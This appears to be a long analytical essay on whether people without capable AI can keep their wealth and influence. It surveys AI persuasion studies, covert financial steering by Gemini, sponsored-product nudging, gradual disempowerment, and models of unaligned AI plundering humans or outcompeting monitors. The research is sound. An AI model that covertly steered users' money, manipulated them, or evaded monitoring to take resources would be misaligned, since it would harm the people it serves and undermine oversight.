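Trammell and Patel propose letting banks invest deposits more freely, which would take pooling further. They start from Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. A bigger fund can hire better managers and pay for more research. AI doesn't remove this advantage if better advice still costs more, because a pool has a bigger budget than any of its members.

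They accept that freer investment of deposits might need stronger deposit insurance, which amounts to a subsidy for banks. Suppose a bank has $95 of insured deposits and $5 of its owners' money. It puts the whole $100 into a project that will be worth $115 or $75, with equal probability. On average the project loses $5, but the owners gain $5. They make $15 if it succeeds and lose only their $5 if it fails, because the insurer covers the other $20 of the loss. The United States had this problem in the 1980s, after it let savings and loan associations invest more freely. More than a thousand of them failed, at a cost to taxpayers of over $100 billion.

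The depositors in this example get none of the upside, since the bank owes them only their deposits and interest. In a credit union the depositors are the owners, so they would get the upside. But they would then profit from gambling at the insurer's expense, so client ownership doesn't solve this problem. A pool without insurance avoids the problem because its members bear the losses, but some of them can't afford to.

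Even if a pool earned the same returns as the richest investors, it would not help people who have no savings to put in, and members who save less than the rich would still own a shrinking share of total wealth.

The most serious objection comes from Trammell and Patel's own argument. If larger sums always earn higher returns, they write, concentrating ownership of capital is efficient. Without legal and practical obstacles, people would hand all their capital to a few investors in exchange for a proportional share of the returns. In the extreme case, the state could own everything, collect the full benefit of scale and divide the income equally. Trammell and Patel think the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy is to keep "real power" widely distributed. A pool that invests and votes for everyone concentrates that power.

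A pool can invest its members' money together and still let them choose how to vote the shares, as Vanguard does. So far, the owners of about 96% of the eligible money have left that choice to Vanguard.

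## Can copying protect people from AI-equipped persuaders?

Index funds, honest advisers and pooled AI preserve people's wealth only while they choose to keep it. Someone can match the market's return for 30 years and then, after a few conversations, sign everything over to a stranger. Or they may keep the money but adopt the stranger's goals, so that the money no longer serves their earlier values. A persuader can let people grow rich before influencing them, and so doesn't need to accumulate wealth faster than they do, as a rival competing for resources would.

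Two of the eleven failures on Christiano's list concern persuasion. In one, attackers exploit weaknesses in people's judgement. In the other, some values spread because they are easier to argue for, even if all sides argue honestly and equally well.

In the comments under his post, Christiano added that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time". This worried him more than people dropping out of the competition. If one of ten equal owners drops out, each of the others goes from a 10% share to about 11%, but if that owner gives everything to one rival, the rival has 20%.

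### When persuasion works like a return gap

A group can lose members to persuaders and still keep its share of the population if it wins over as many people as it loses. Suppose two groups with opposing values spend the same fraction of their resources on persuasion. Suppose also that a group with nearly all the resources would convert 6% of its remaining opponents each year, and that this rate is proportional to a group's share of resources. If one group has 20% of the people and resources, it converts 1.2% of the other 80%, or 0.96% of everyone. The larger group converts 4.8% of the 20%, which is also 0.96% of everyone. Both groups keep their size, as the strategy-stealing assumption predicts.

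Suppose one group's rate is 4% while the other's stays at 6%. The ratio between the groups shifts by about 2% a year, much as it would if the first group earned two percentage points less on its wealth. After 50 years, the less persuasive group's position relative to the other is about 37% of what it was at the start. The result is the same whether the other group has better persuaders or an easier message, so it covers both of Christiano's versions.

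People without AI are likely to be less persuasive than those who have it. A rival who has handed his affairs to an AI may also never read their replies. And persuading a neighbour doesn't recover what someone has already lost, such as savings she was talked into signing away.

### How persuasive is AI?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first direct comparisons of AI and human persuaders. The study assigned 900 people to ten-minute online debates on questions such as school uniforms, against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents saw the person's age, gender, education and politics. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than a human when it had these details. Without them, its advantage could have been due to chance.

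This does not prove that AI persuades by tailoring its arguments to each person, though many readers took it that way. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported that the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal details was not statistically significant either (P = 0.07, corrected from 0.04). *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

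The largest study suggests that AI models persuade people with facts, or claims that sound like facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models by having them argue with British adults about 707 political issues. Using personal information about the participants added less than half a percentage point to the average change in opinion. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade.

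The same instruction made models less accurate. Fact-checks rated 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims as accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. But lying didn't make the models persuasive, since a model told to invent information made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four times as far as traditional campaign advertisements had moved people in earlier elections. The American conversations took roughly six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*).

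Unlike these studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) pitted AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against people who persuade for a living. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, 4.6 points less than AI did.

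The researchers then tested whether the debaters could copy the AI. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against it, read its instructions, and looked up what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

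The debaters had evidently understood the strategy but couldn't type fast enough to carry it out. They wrote 54 words per reply in about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. A pensioner who receives the AI's messages has little hope of copying it if the best debaters in the world can't do so with its instructions in front of them.

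| Study | People persuaded | Typical length | Immediate effect | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 participants | 10 minutes | With personal details, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | 9 minutes | 9.4 points on average, 15.9 for the most persuasive combination of methods | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
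| Lin and colleagues | 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians, 2,118 Poles | 6 minutes in the United States | Among opponents, 3.9 points towards Harris or 1.5 towards Trump; about 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third after a month in the American study |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 4,055 in the opinion studies | 14 minutes | 12.9 points among those surveyed again | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

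Newer models seem to be more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models released in late 2025 were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, which older models had only matched. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that models with greater general capability change more minds, while weaker ones often harden people's original opinions. Someone without capable AI who uses an old model to answer a rival's campaign might therefore do worse than if they had stayed silent.

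But a model doesn't have to be large to persuade well. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most convincing. With its help, an open model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Both small charities and swindlers could use this method.

### From opinions to money

Changing people's opinions doesn't necessarily change what they do with their money. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026) therefore measured what 14,779 British adults did after talking to a chatbot. In two experiments, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts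 about the issue was among the best methods for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign.

The effect on behaviour was strongest among people who already sympathised with the cause. So a persuader may be able to take people's money without changing their values. The grandmother who saved to protect forests could still love forests and give her savings to a forest charity that the persuader controls.

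AI is better than professionals at getting small donations. Hackenburg and colleagues let people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by less than 7 pence.

The best evidence on investment choices comes from Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance experiments, people divided a hypothetical sum ($1,000 for the Americans) between a safe fund and a risky one. They then either discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly instructed to favour one of the funds, or read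 cards with a similar slant. Finally, they divided the money again and could stake a real bonus of about a dollar on their choice.

People who talked to Gemini were more likely than those who read the cards to switch to the fund it favoured, and more likely to stake their own money. This was true whether or not the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as fear and false promises. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of its replies contained such tactics when they told it to use them, and 8.8% when they gave it only the secret goal. The model was not consistently more persuasive when more of its replies were manipulative, so a filter that looks for manipulative language could miss effective persuaders.

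Sellers can use gentler methods too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots told to promote sponsored books praised them lavishly, used about 67 more words to describe each, and hedged their descriptions of the alternatives. Each description could look reasonable to a customer who never saw what an unpaid adviser would have written.

These experiments involved pennies and honest debriefings, so they can't show how many people would give a swindler their life savings. But AI makes fraud cheaper, because a swindler no longer has to pay someone to write to each victim. Suppose one conversation in a thousand succeeds. If a conversation costs $5 in wages, each success costs $5,000, and only people with substantial savings are worth deceiving. If AI does the same work for 5 cents, each success costs $50, and being poor no longer offers much protection from swindlers.

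### A small yearly chance of a large loss

Suppose each member of a group has a yearly chance *p* of handing over a fraction *f* of their wealth. If their investments match the market, the group as a whole keeps (1 − *pf*)ᵗ of its relative position after *t* years. The table compares this loss with the loss from a return gap, for investments that earn 7%.

| Yearly chance | Part handed over | Equivalent return gap, in points | Position the group keeps after 50 years | Members who never hand anything over |
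|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Half | 0.27 | 88% | 78% |
| 2% | A tenth | 0.21 | 90% | 36% |
| 2% | Half | 1.07 | 61% | 36% |
| 3.7% | Half | 1.98 | 39% | 15% |

A 3.7% chance each year of being persuaded to give away half of one's wealth costs as much, on average, as earning 5% a year when others earn 7%. Even a yearly chance of one in 200 costs more than most index funds charge.

The losses are also spread less evenly than those from a return gap, which reduces every member's position by the same fraction. With a 2% chance each year of losing half their position, 36% of members lose nothing in 50 years, 37% lose half once, and about a quarter keep at most a quarter of their position. Those who lose nothing may see no need for protection.

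Nobody has measured *p* and *f* for AI-equipped persuaders, so the table shows only which values would matter. It probably understates the loss if persuaders concentrate on the richest members. It overstates the loss if some of the money goes to causes the owner would have chosen anyway, or to other people without AI.

### Reasons to expect less

The effects measured in experiments fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again and found that about 14% of AI's effect on opinions remained. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Among people who received a new £1 about four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, those who had talked to Claude or a canvasser did not donate detectably more than those who hadn't.

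Because the effect of persuasion fades, people's values are better protected than their wealth. Someone who regrets a transfer after ten months may find that the money is gone. Nobody knows yet whether a persuader who comes back every week can stop the effect from fading.

Attention is also scarce. The participants were paid, and most people would not spend 14 minutes debating policy with an unknown chatbot. In Waldron's article, David Rand, one of the researchers behind the election experiments, calls getting people to engage a high bar. Companies whose chatbots people consult every day already have that engagement. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could gain influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if every user had equal access.

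Rival persuaders may also cancel each other out. Voters could hear from chatbots on both sides, whereas the election experiments gave each person only one. Competition is more likely to protect people's votes than their savings. If two fundraisers compete for the same $100, each may weaken the other's case, but neither gains by persuading the owner to keep it.

Finally, people can benefit from persuasion when the arguments are true. Rand and his colleagues found that chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, even when people think they are talking to a human expert. Christiano's idea of flexible influence allows for such changes of mind, because people who don't yet know what they want in the long run may need good arguments to find out. Someone persuaded by true arguments to fund malaria research hasn't lost influence in any sense that should worry them.

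People can't easily tell which arguments are true. In the experiments with debaters, the share of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied (correlation 0.05). Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* likewise reports that AI persuades equally well with truths and lies.

### Isolation

People who never read a persuader's messages can't be swayed by them. But a commenter in the online discussion *General alignment plus human values or alignment via human* argues that unless AI can tell honest philosophy from philosophy written to persuade, incautious people will be compromised and cautious ones will cut themselves off from other people's ideas.

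Isolation is especially harmful for someone without AI. A shopkeeper who ignores every message an AI might have written would miss offers from suppliers, letters from her landlord and free second opinions from chatbots. Being less informed might also make her an easier target, because AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 for the better informed). Her friends could still pass on what a chatbot had persuaded them of.

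She would give up less under a narrower rule: read whatever she likes, but never discuss her savings with anyone who contacted her first. She would lose a few good offers but keep most of the benefits of conversation.

### Trusts and waiting periods

Because the effects of persuasion fade, waiting before carrying out a decision should prevent many mistakes. In the studies that measured this fading, the effect on opinions shrank by roughly 60% after a month and by about 85% after five to ten months. Nobody tested a waiting period on large transfers, and a persuader who knows about the delay can keep talking until it ends.

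A trust can limit the damage further. Suppose a family faces a 2% yearly chance of giving away half of the wealth it can access, and keeps four fifths of its wealth in a trust that no persuader can open. Each mistake then costs a tenth of its total wealth instead of half. Over 50 years, families like this would keep 90% of their relative position instead of 61%, before subtracting the cost of the trust.

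The trust is worth having if it costs less than about 0.8% of the family's wealth a year. That is $2,000 for a family with $250,000 but only $40 for one with $5,000, which won't pay for a lawyer. Poorer families could instead ask a relative to countersign every large withdrawal. This costs nothing, although the persuader may then start writing to the relative.

Commitments also reduce flexibility. If the founder of a trust can't change its terms, they can't change them even after a true argument has changed their mind. The trust may also hold the wrong investments for decades. And if the persuader reaches the founder before the trust exists, the trust will protect the persuader's wishes instead of the founder's.

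### Protective law

A law can protect people who have neither savings to put in a trust nor time to read about AI. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act already prohibits AI that uses subliminal techniques or exploits vulnerabilities, but only if it causes, or is likely to cause, "significant harm". If a company's chatbot talked ten million people into wasting $20 each, the company would take $200 million from them, though perhaps no single customer would suffer significant harm.

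Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, expect that campaign rules will have to require disclosure when voters are talking to AI, openness about how companies train persuasive models, and limits on political outreach. Disclosure alone may achieve little. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

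Warnings about bias seem to work better, judging by *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. But in that experiment ChatGPT was correcting misconceptions about economics, so a warning that makes people distrust a chatbot can also keep them from learning something true. A dishonest rival could also spread such warnings about honest advisers.

Lawmakers could instead limit how fast and how much an AI persuader may write, since such a limit erased AI's advantage over coached debaters. Yet an AI writing at human speed still changes minds, and one company could run thousands of slow conversations at once. Criminals with small open models would ignore the limit. Protective laws require little directly from the people they protect, but people without AI depend on governments to pass and enforce them, and AI-equipped actors may have more influence over lawmakers.

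### An AI that warns its owner

A person's own AI could warn them when somebody is trying to manipulate them, and some evidence supports this. In the fraud experiment described earlier, models almost never withdrew their warnings when investors pressed them to. AI is also good at checking facts. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, an AI's accuracy ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

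An assistant could check 37 claims while its user was still reading the first. But the researchers checked claims after the conversations, so they didn't test whether live corrections would have protected people. An argument can also mislead by leaving out facts, even if a fact-checker approves every sentence.

The assistant has to be loyal to the user as well as competent. If a self-interested adviser controls it, it may warn the user about every persuader except that adviser. A weaker model that the user controls could still catch simple frauds, though it would probably miss subtler ones.

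Some protection needs very little intelligence. A person could decide in advance that no transfer above $1,000 may go to a new recipient for three months, and that nobody can shorten the delay. Software could enforce this rule without evaluating the persuader's arguments. A bank could also enforce it without AI, if it were willing to refuse its customers' instructions. Customers would have to wait three months even when they had a good reason to move their money quickly.

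## Will the claims of people without AI still be honoured?

A bank that delays hasty transfers protects its customer only as long as the bank and the courts agree that the money is hers. Stocks also depend on other people recognising the owner's claim. Someone who owns a millionth of every listed company holds only an entry in a register. That entry is worth something because companies pay dividends to the people in the register, judges order them to pay if they refuse, and police enforce the judges' orders.

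A person without AI can lose wealth even if nobody breaks the law. Suppose a company whose shares trade at $100 offers its shareholders one new share at $50 for each share they own, and gives them ten days to accept. Shareholders with AI accept within seconds, but a pensioner without it doesn't open the letter for two weeks. If almost everyone else has accepted, each share is now worth about $75, so she has lost a quarter of her investment to the other shareholders. Some countries would make the company sell the rights she didn't use and send her the money. People without AI need rules like this, which will last only if somebody wants to keep them.

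### Why states have needed their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served people partly because they needed people's labour, taxes and consent. Citizens influence a state deliberately when they vote or protest, but they also influence it without trying, because a government that ruins its workers loses the labour and taxes it depends on. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

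A government that lives on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to educate them and protect what they earn. If most of its revenue comes from the profits of AI companies, that reason weakens. Governments in some oil-rich states already depend less on their citizens, and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

Governments have also needed people to staff the police and the army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, and an army that a government mistreats can overthrow it. A government that used drones instead would not depend on soldiers' willingness to fire. With AI, it could also watch far more people and stop a protest before it starts.

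The law may also become too complicated for people to use without AI if AI does most of the work of drafting laws and deciding cases. The pensioner would still have rights on paper, but she wouldn't know which of them the company had violated.

Governments could make these changes without meaning to harm anyone. AI administration is cheap, and a state that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Companies that have replaced workers with AI can spend some of the profits lobbying for laws that help them replace more. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich in absolute terms and keep voting but have little say in the economy or the government. In the worse outcome, AI outbids them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

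The paper is mainly about humans losing power to AI, but its argument applies equally to people without AI even if every AI obeys its owner. The state then depends on the owners for its revenue and police software, and it can neglect everybody else.

The evidence is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Courts protect the savings of pensioners, who neither work nor fight, but pensioners have children who work, and workers support pensions that they expect to draw themselves. No modern state has had a whole population it didn't need, so nobody knows how long votes alone would protect people's savings.

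### Replies to the argument

The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that humans can lose their wages without losing economic power. The income that workers no longer earn goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and superhuman AI can invest it for them. He accepts that these owners would be a small fraction of humanity and power could become very concentrated, but he doubts that all humans would lose it. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI assistants to warn them, and a group that small could probably reach an agreement.

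In the comments, a co-author of the paper objects that property rights seem stable in countries like Britain because the state enforces them, so people who live on capital depend more heavily on the state. Davidson asks why they would depend on it more than today, since property already relies on the state completely. Part of the answer is that wages don't rely on it completely, because an employer who stops paying loses the worker's labour the next day. A company that stops paying dividends to a small shareholder loses nothing unless a court intervenes. As people's income shifts from wages to dividends, they become less able to defend it themselves and more dependent on the state.

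The same author adds that officials can collect money in someone's name without giving them any say over it. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king can't spend the revenue. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the blogger Beren notes that the landed aristocracy lost most of its relative power in the Industrial Revolution, even though it owned most of the capital and controlled politics.

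Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a case similar to Davidson's in an online discussion of the paper. If each AI reliably serves one person, he expects the people who run companies and governments to ask their AI whether a proposed reform would take away their power, and to oppose it if so. Each can do this out of self-interest, without coordinating with the others. He also thinks they could easily keep everyone else alive, since feeding all of humanity costs about 1% of world output, but he doesn't think the typical person should find this reassuring.

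Keeping people alive would barely slow a state's growth. Suppose its economy grows 10% a year if it reinvests all its output, and proportionally less if it reinvests less. If the state spends 1% of output on food for its people, it grows 9.9% a year, and after 50 years it is 96% as large as a rival that spends nothing. If it spends 20% on giving them a comfortable life, it grows 8% a year and ends up only 40% as large. One of Greenblatt's critics feared that states that support their people would lose out to states that don't. Honouring property puts a state under less of this pressure, because a citizen who reinvests her dividends doesn't slow the economy.

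Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer have to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work. They acknowledge that a ruling elite with robotic soldiers might not need any popular support to suppress a revolt. But they suggest that people who are no longer economically necessary could still be powerful if they could do enough damage to demand a say.

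A co-author of the disempowerment paper replied that engineered viruses, their example of such damage, threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on computers. If the threat worked, the state would have a reason to keep its population small and closely guarded.

Davidson proposes a form of universal basic capital that would suit people without AI. The state would tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them by law to keep it invested and spend only the income. They could simply hold an index fund.

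| Reply | What protects people | Do they need AI of their own? |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, on investment | AI invests their capital | Yes, or an honest intermediary or index fund |
| Davidson, on politics | AI represents each person's political interests | Yes |
| Greenblatt | AI advisers warn powerful people before they lose power | Yes, and everyone else depends on those people's goodwill |
| Trammell and Patel, on democracy | Votes | No, while elections still decide who governs |
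| Trammell and Patel, on destruction | The ability to do damage | Probably, if AI-equipped police are looking for them |
| Davidson, on grants of capital | Property that the law gives to everyone | No, but the state has to keep enforcing the law |

The replies that work without personal AI depend on the state. A later government could repeal Davidson's law, but it would have to take property out of millions of people's accounts, which is harder to do quietly than letting a benefit lag behind prices.

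Small savers also benefit from owning the same shares as everybody else. A pensioner with ten shares has the same rights per share as a billionaire with a million, so a judge who ignored the pensioner's rights would weaken the billionaire's too. Lawmakers can still treat small owners differently, for example with fees or deadlines that hurt only them.

### A game the cautious player loses

Even when both sides can do the same things, one side may take risks that the other is unwilling to copy. Wei Dai invented a game to illustrate this, in which at most one of the two players can win. The cautious player wants to win, but would much rather the other player won than that both lost. The reckless player cares only about winning.

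| Outcome | Cautious player gets | Reckless player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious player wins | 3 | 0 |
| Reckless player wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

The cautious player moves first and can press a button, pass, or surrender. Pressing the button ends the game, with a 60% chance that the player who pressed it wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If the cautious player passes, the reckless player gets the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

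1. On the reckless player's turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing. The reckless player will press.
2. The cautious player foresees this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to them.
3. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to the cautious player.
4. Surrendering is worth 2, so the cautious player surrenders.

The reckless player wins without pressing the button. The cautious player could press it first, but pressing carries a 40% risk of getting nothing and is worth 1.8 on average, so they give up and get 2. If they valued the other player's victory at less than 1.8, they would press and win 60% of the time. The cautious player would do better, averaging 2.5, if both passed, but the reckless player has no reason to keep a promise to pass.

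People without AI may also have a worse button. If the cautious player's button won only 20% of the time and otherwise made both players lose, pressing it would be worth 0.6. The cautious player would then surrender to any rival whose victory they valued at more than 0.6, including rivals they strongly disliked.

Taylor's copying theorem doesn't apply here because the game isn't unit-sum. The payoffs add up to 3 if the cautious player wins, 5 if the reckless player wins, and 0 if both lose. Greenblatt replied that the real contest would be mostly unit-sum if people had completely solved alignment. People who care mainly about the long-run future want resources, and any resources one side doesn't get go to another. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy everything it reached.

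Dai answered that even if no war ever happens, the possibility of one means that the total isn't fixed, and the more altruistic side can't copy a threat of mutual destruction. Competitors may also waste resources in a race to settle space. In Dai's example, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by using up some of what they have. If they spend *a* and *b*, the first player ends up with

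0.5 − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

When each responds as well as possible to the other, both spend 0.25. They split the second galaxy equally and end up with 0.75 each, although they could have had 1 each if neither had raced.

Greenblatt doubted that using more resources would win much more territory, because a very small fraction of them may be enough to send probes at close to the maximum speed. He also expected the competitors to negotiate. But even if Dai is right about the race, each player in the example still owns half of what remains, so waste alone doesn't change anyone's share. In the button game, by contrast, nobody wastes anything, and the cautious player loses because the other is willing to risk more.

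The threat in Christiano's example also depends on what each side has to lose. A group with 1% of the world's resources threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. If the majority believes the group would do it with probability *q*, refusing leaves the majority with 99 × (1 − *q*) percent on average, and giving in leaves it with 50%, so giving in is better for it if *q* is above about 49.5%. A smaller demand can succeed with a much less credible threat. Even if *q* is only 1%, the majority could give up almost one percent of the world's resources without being worse off than if it refused, and this would nearly double the group's holdings. The majority can't sensibly make the same threat, because it would be risking 99% to gain 1%.

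This calculation ignores the risk that a majority that pays one blackmailer will then be threatened by others. A firm policy of refusing could therefore serve it better. People without AI would find such a policy hard to keep if an AI-equipped group threatened them with a plague, because even those who own little could lose their lives.

### When a stronger party trades, taxes or takes

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models an AI that does not care about humans and wants something they own, such as zinc. How the AI treats them depends on what they can do in return. In every case below except the first, it also depends on whether the AI is patient enough to value future zinc.

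| Situation | What protects humans | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing theft costs humans less than letting it happen | Courts and police | Trades |
| Humans can't punish the AI, but can move to the territory of a rival AI | The threat of leaving | Takes a little |
| Humans can't leave, but the AI will go on ruling them | The zinc they will produce in future | Taxes them |
| The AI gets only one chance to take anything | They produce only what they need themselves | Pays in advance for more |

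In the case where humans can't leave, the AI gets *S* if it takes everything this year. People then have little reason to work, so it gets a smaller amount, *s*, in every later year. If it taxes them, it gets *T* every year. Let *δ* be what a unit of zinc next year is worth to it, compared with a unit now. It prefers taxing if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI taxes when *δ* is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient enough, and concludes that full-scale plunder requires an AI that is both impatient and too strong for humans to punish or escape.

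That is encouraging for people who produce something, but not for people who live on income from shares. A miner digs less next year if a ruler takes her zinc, but an automated mine produces as much as before if the ruler takes her shares in it. Suppose the ruler would get 100 every year from seizing the shares but only 40 from taxing them. Then *s* equals *S*, the left side of the formula is zero, and even a very patient ruler takes the shares. Other owners might invest less for fear of being next, which would give the ruler some reason to hold back, but they would have no such fear if the ruler took shares only from people without AI.

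Punishment also works differently when a company with AI faces households without it. If the company wrongly takes $50 from each of a million customers and a lawsuit costs $5,000, no customer will sue alone. Their combined claim of $50 million would pay for good lawyers with AI of their own, so people without AI need laws that let them sue as a group.

Thompson assumes that humans still produce something the AI wants. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, examines what happens as that stops being true. Humans and an AI bargain over how to divide all resources. Let *θ* be the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without human help, and *γ* the cost that humans could impose on it if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output. An AI that doesn't care about humans will agree to leave them a share of resources only if that share is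 below

1 − *θ* + *γ*.

If the AI can do 40% of its work alone and humans could destroy 10% of its output, the limit on humans' share is 70%. If it can do 95% alone and humans could destroy 2%, the limit is 7%. Humans may get much less than the limit if the AI bargains well.

Mohseni asks whether people would be as well off as they were before AI, which is easier to achieve than keeping their share of resources. In the version of the model used for calculations, if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need only a fifth as many to live as well as before. They could therefore lose four fifths of their share without becoming poorer.

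People whose work an AI needs aren't protected if others can replace them. If an AI needs electricians and can choose among thousands of identical ones, they undercut each other until each gets only what they would have had without a deal. People have bargaining power when they control something the AI can't get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small elite controls an input such as computing power. The elite stays above its old standard of living until the AI hardly needs anyone, while the rest of the population depends much earlier on the AI caring about them.

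Both papers are about humans facing AI. Mohseni explains that if AI remains a tool, the stronger party is the people who control it, and how much they care about everyone else replaces the AI's alignment. The formulas still apply because they require only a stronger and a weaker party, but the likely values to put into them are different. People with AI have relatives without it, live under the same courts as everyone else, and compete with each other for customers. But they are mortal, so they may be less patient than Thompson's AI and more tempted to take what they can now.

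### Forbidding what people can't copy

Elections help people without AI because each person gets one vote regardless of wealth, so a group with 30% of the wealth may have 80% of the votes. Christiano points out that a majority doesn't need to copy a strategy it can ban. For example, voters who can't afford private drone armies can ban them.

A ban works only if AI systems gain nothing by breaking it. Mohseni considers systems that leave humans a fraction *x* of their resources and compete with cheating systems that leave humans nothing. Monitors catch a cheating system with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources. If *σq* is below *x*, the cheating systems outgrow the honest ones.

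The same arithmetic applies to companies that owe a tenth of their resources to small shareholders. If a company that refuses to pay has a 15% chance of losing half its resources, its expected loss is 7.5%, which is less than the 10% it owes, so companies that refuse will outgrow those that pay. If the chance is 25%, the expected loss is 12.5%, which is more than the company would save by refusing.

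People without AI would find it hard to catch cheats themselves. Like the members of a pension fund, they would need independent inspectors, with AI about as good as that of those being inspected. In Mohseni's model, if the inspectors come from the population they inspect, they catch fewer cheats as cheating spreads. Suppose honest inspectors catch 40% of cheats, and each cheat they catch loses half its resources. Cheating then dies out if fewer than half the companies cheat, but takes over if more than half do.

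Some bans need less expertise to enforce. Large data centres use so much electricity that an official without AI could use power bills to find any that a company had built without permission. It would be much harder for the official to check whether a data centre was being used to find ways to cheat small shareholders.

Somebody also has to act on what the inspectors find. If a company refuses to pay, voters need police who are willing and able to enter its buildings. If the company supplies the software the police use or most of the government's revenue, voters may not have such police, and a majority could pass laws without being able to enforce them.

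Voters can probably get the best terms while the state still needs their work. Mohseni explains that a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. He says commitments are most likely to hold if both sides make them while the weaker side still has leverage. Voters could insist, for example, that inspectors own their AI and computers, or that at least half of the police are human. Human officers would cost more every year, and a later government could repeal the rule. But while the rule lasted, a government that wanted to ignore the courts would have to give the order to people who could refuse.

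## Can a small firm without capable AI keep its share of a market?

A small bakery's income depends on baking bread about as well and as cheaply as its rivals do. Courts can make a company pay its shareholders, but they can't make anyone buy bread from a particular bakery. Someone who owns a millionth of every company doesn't need to care who sells the bread, because customers who leave one company mostly go to another that the investor also partly owns. The bakery can't spread its sales across everything people buy in the same way.

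### How long a 10% margin lasts

Suppose a small firm sells 10,000 garden chairs a year at $100 each. A chair costs $90 to make and sell, including a fair wage for the owner, so the firm's margin is 10% and its profit is $100,000 a year. Its rivals have the same costs until AI cuts theirs by 15%, to $76.50 a chair, and they lower their prices. The owner has $100,000 in reserve and matches their prices, so she keeps her customers.

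| Rivals' new price | Rivals' profit per chair | Her profit per chair | How long her reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | $18.50 | $5 | She doesn't need it |
| $90 | $13.50 | $0 | She doesn't need it |
| $85 | $8.50 | −$5 | 2 years |
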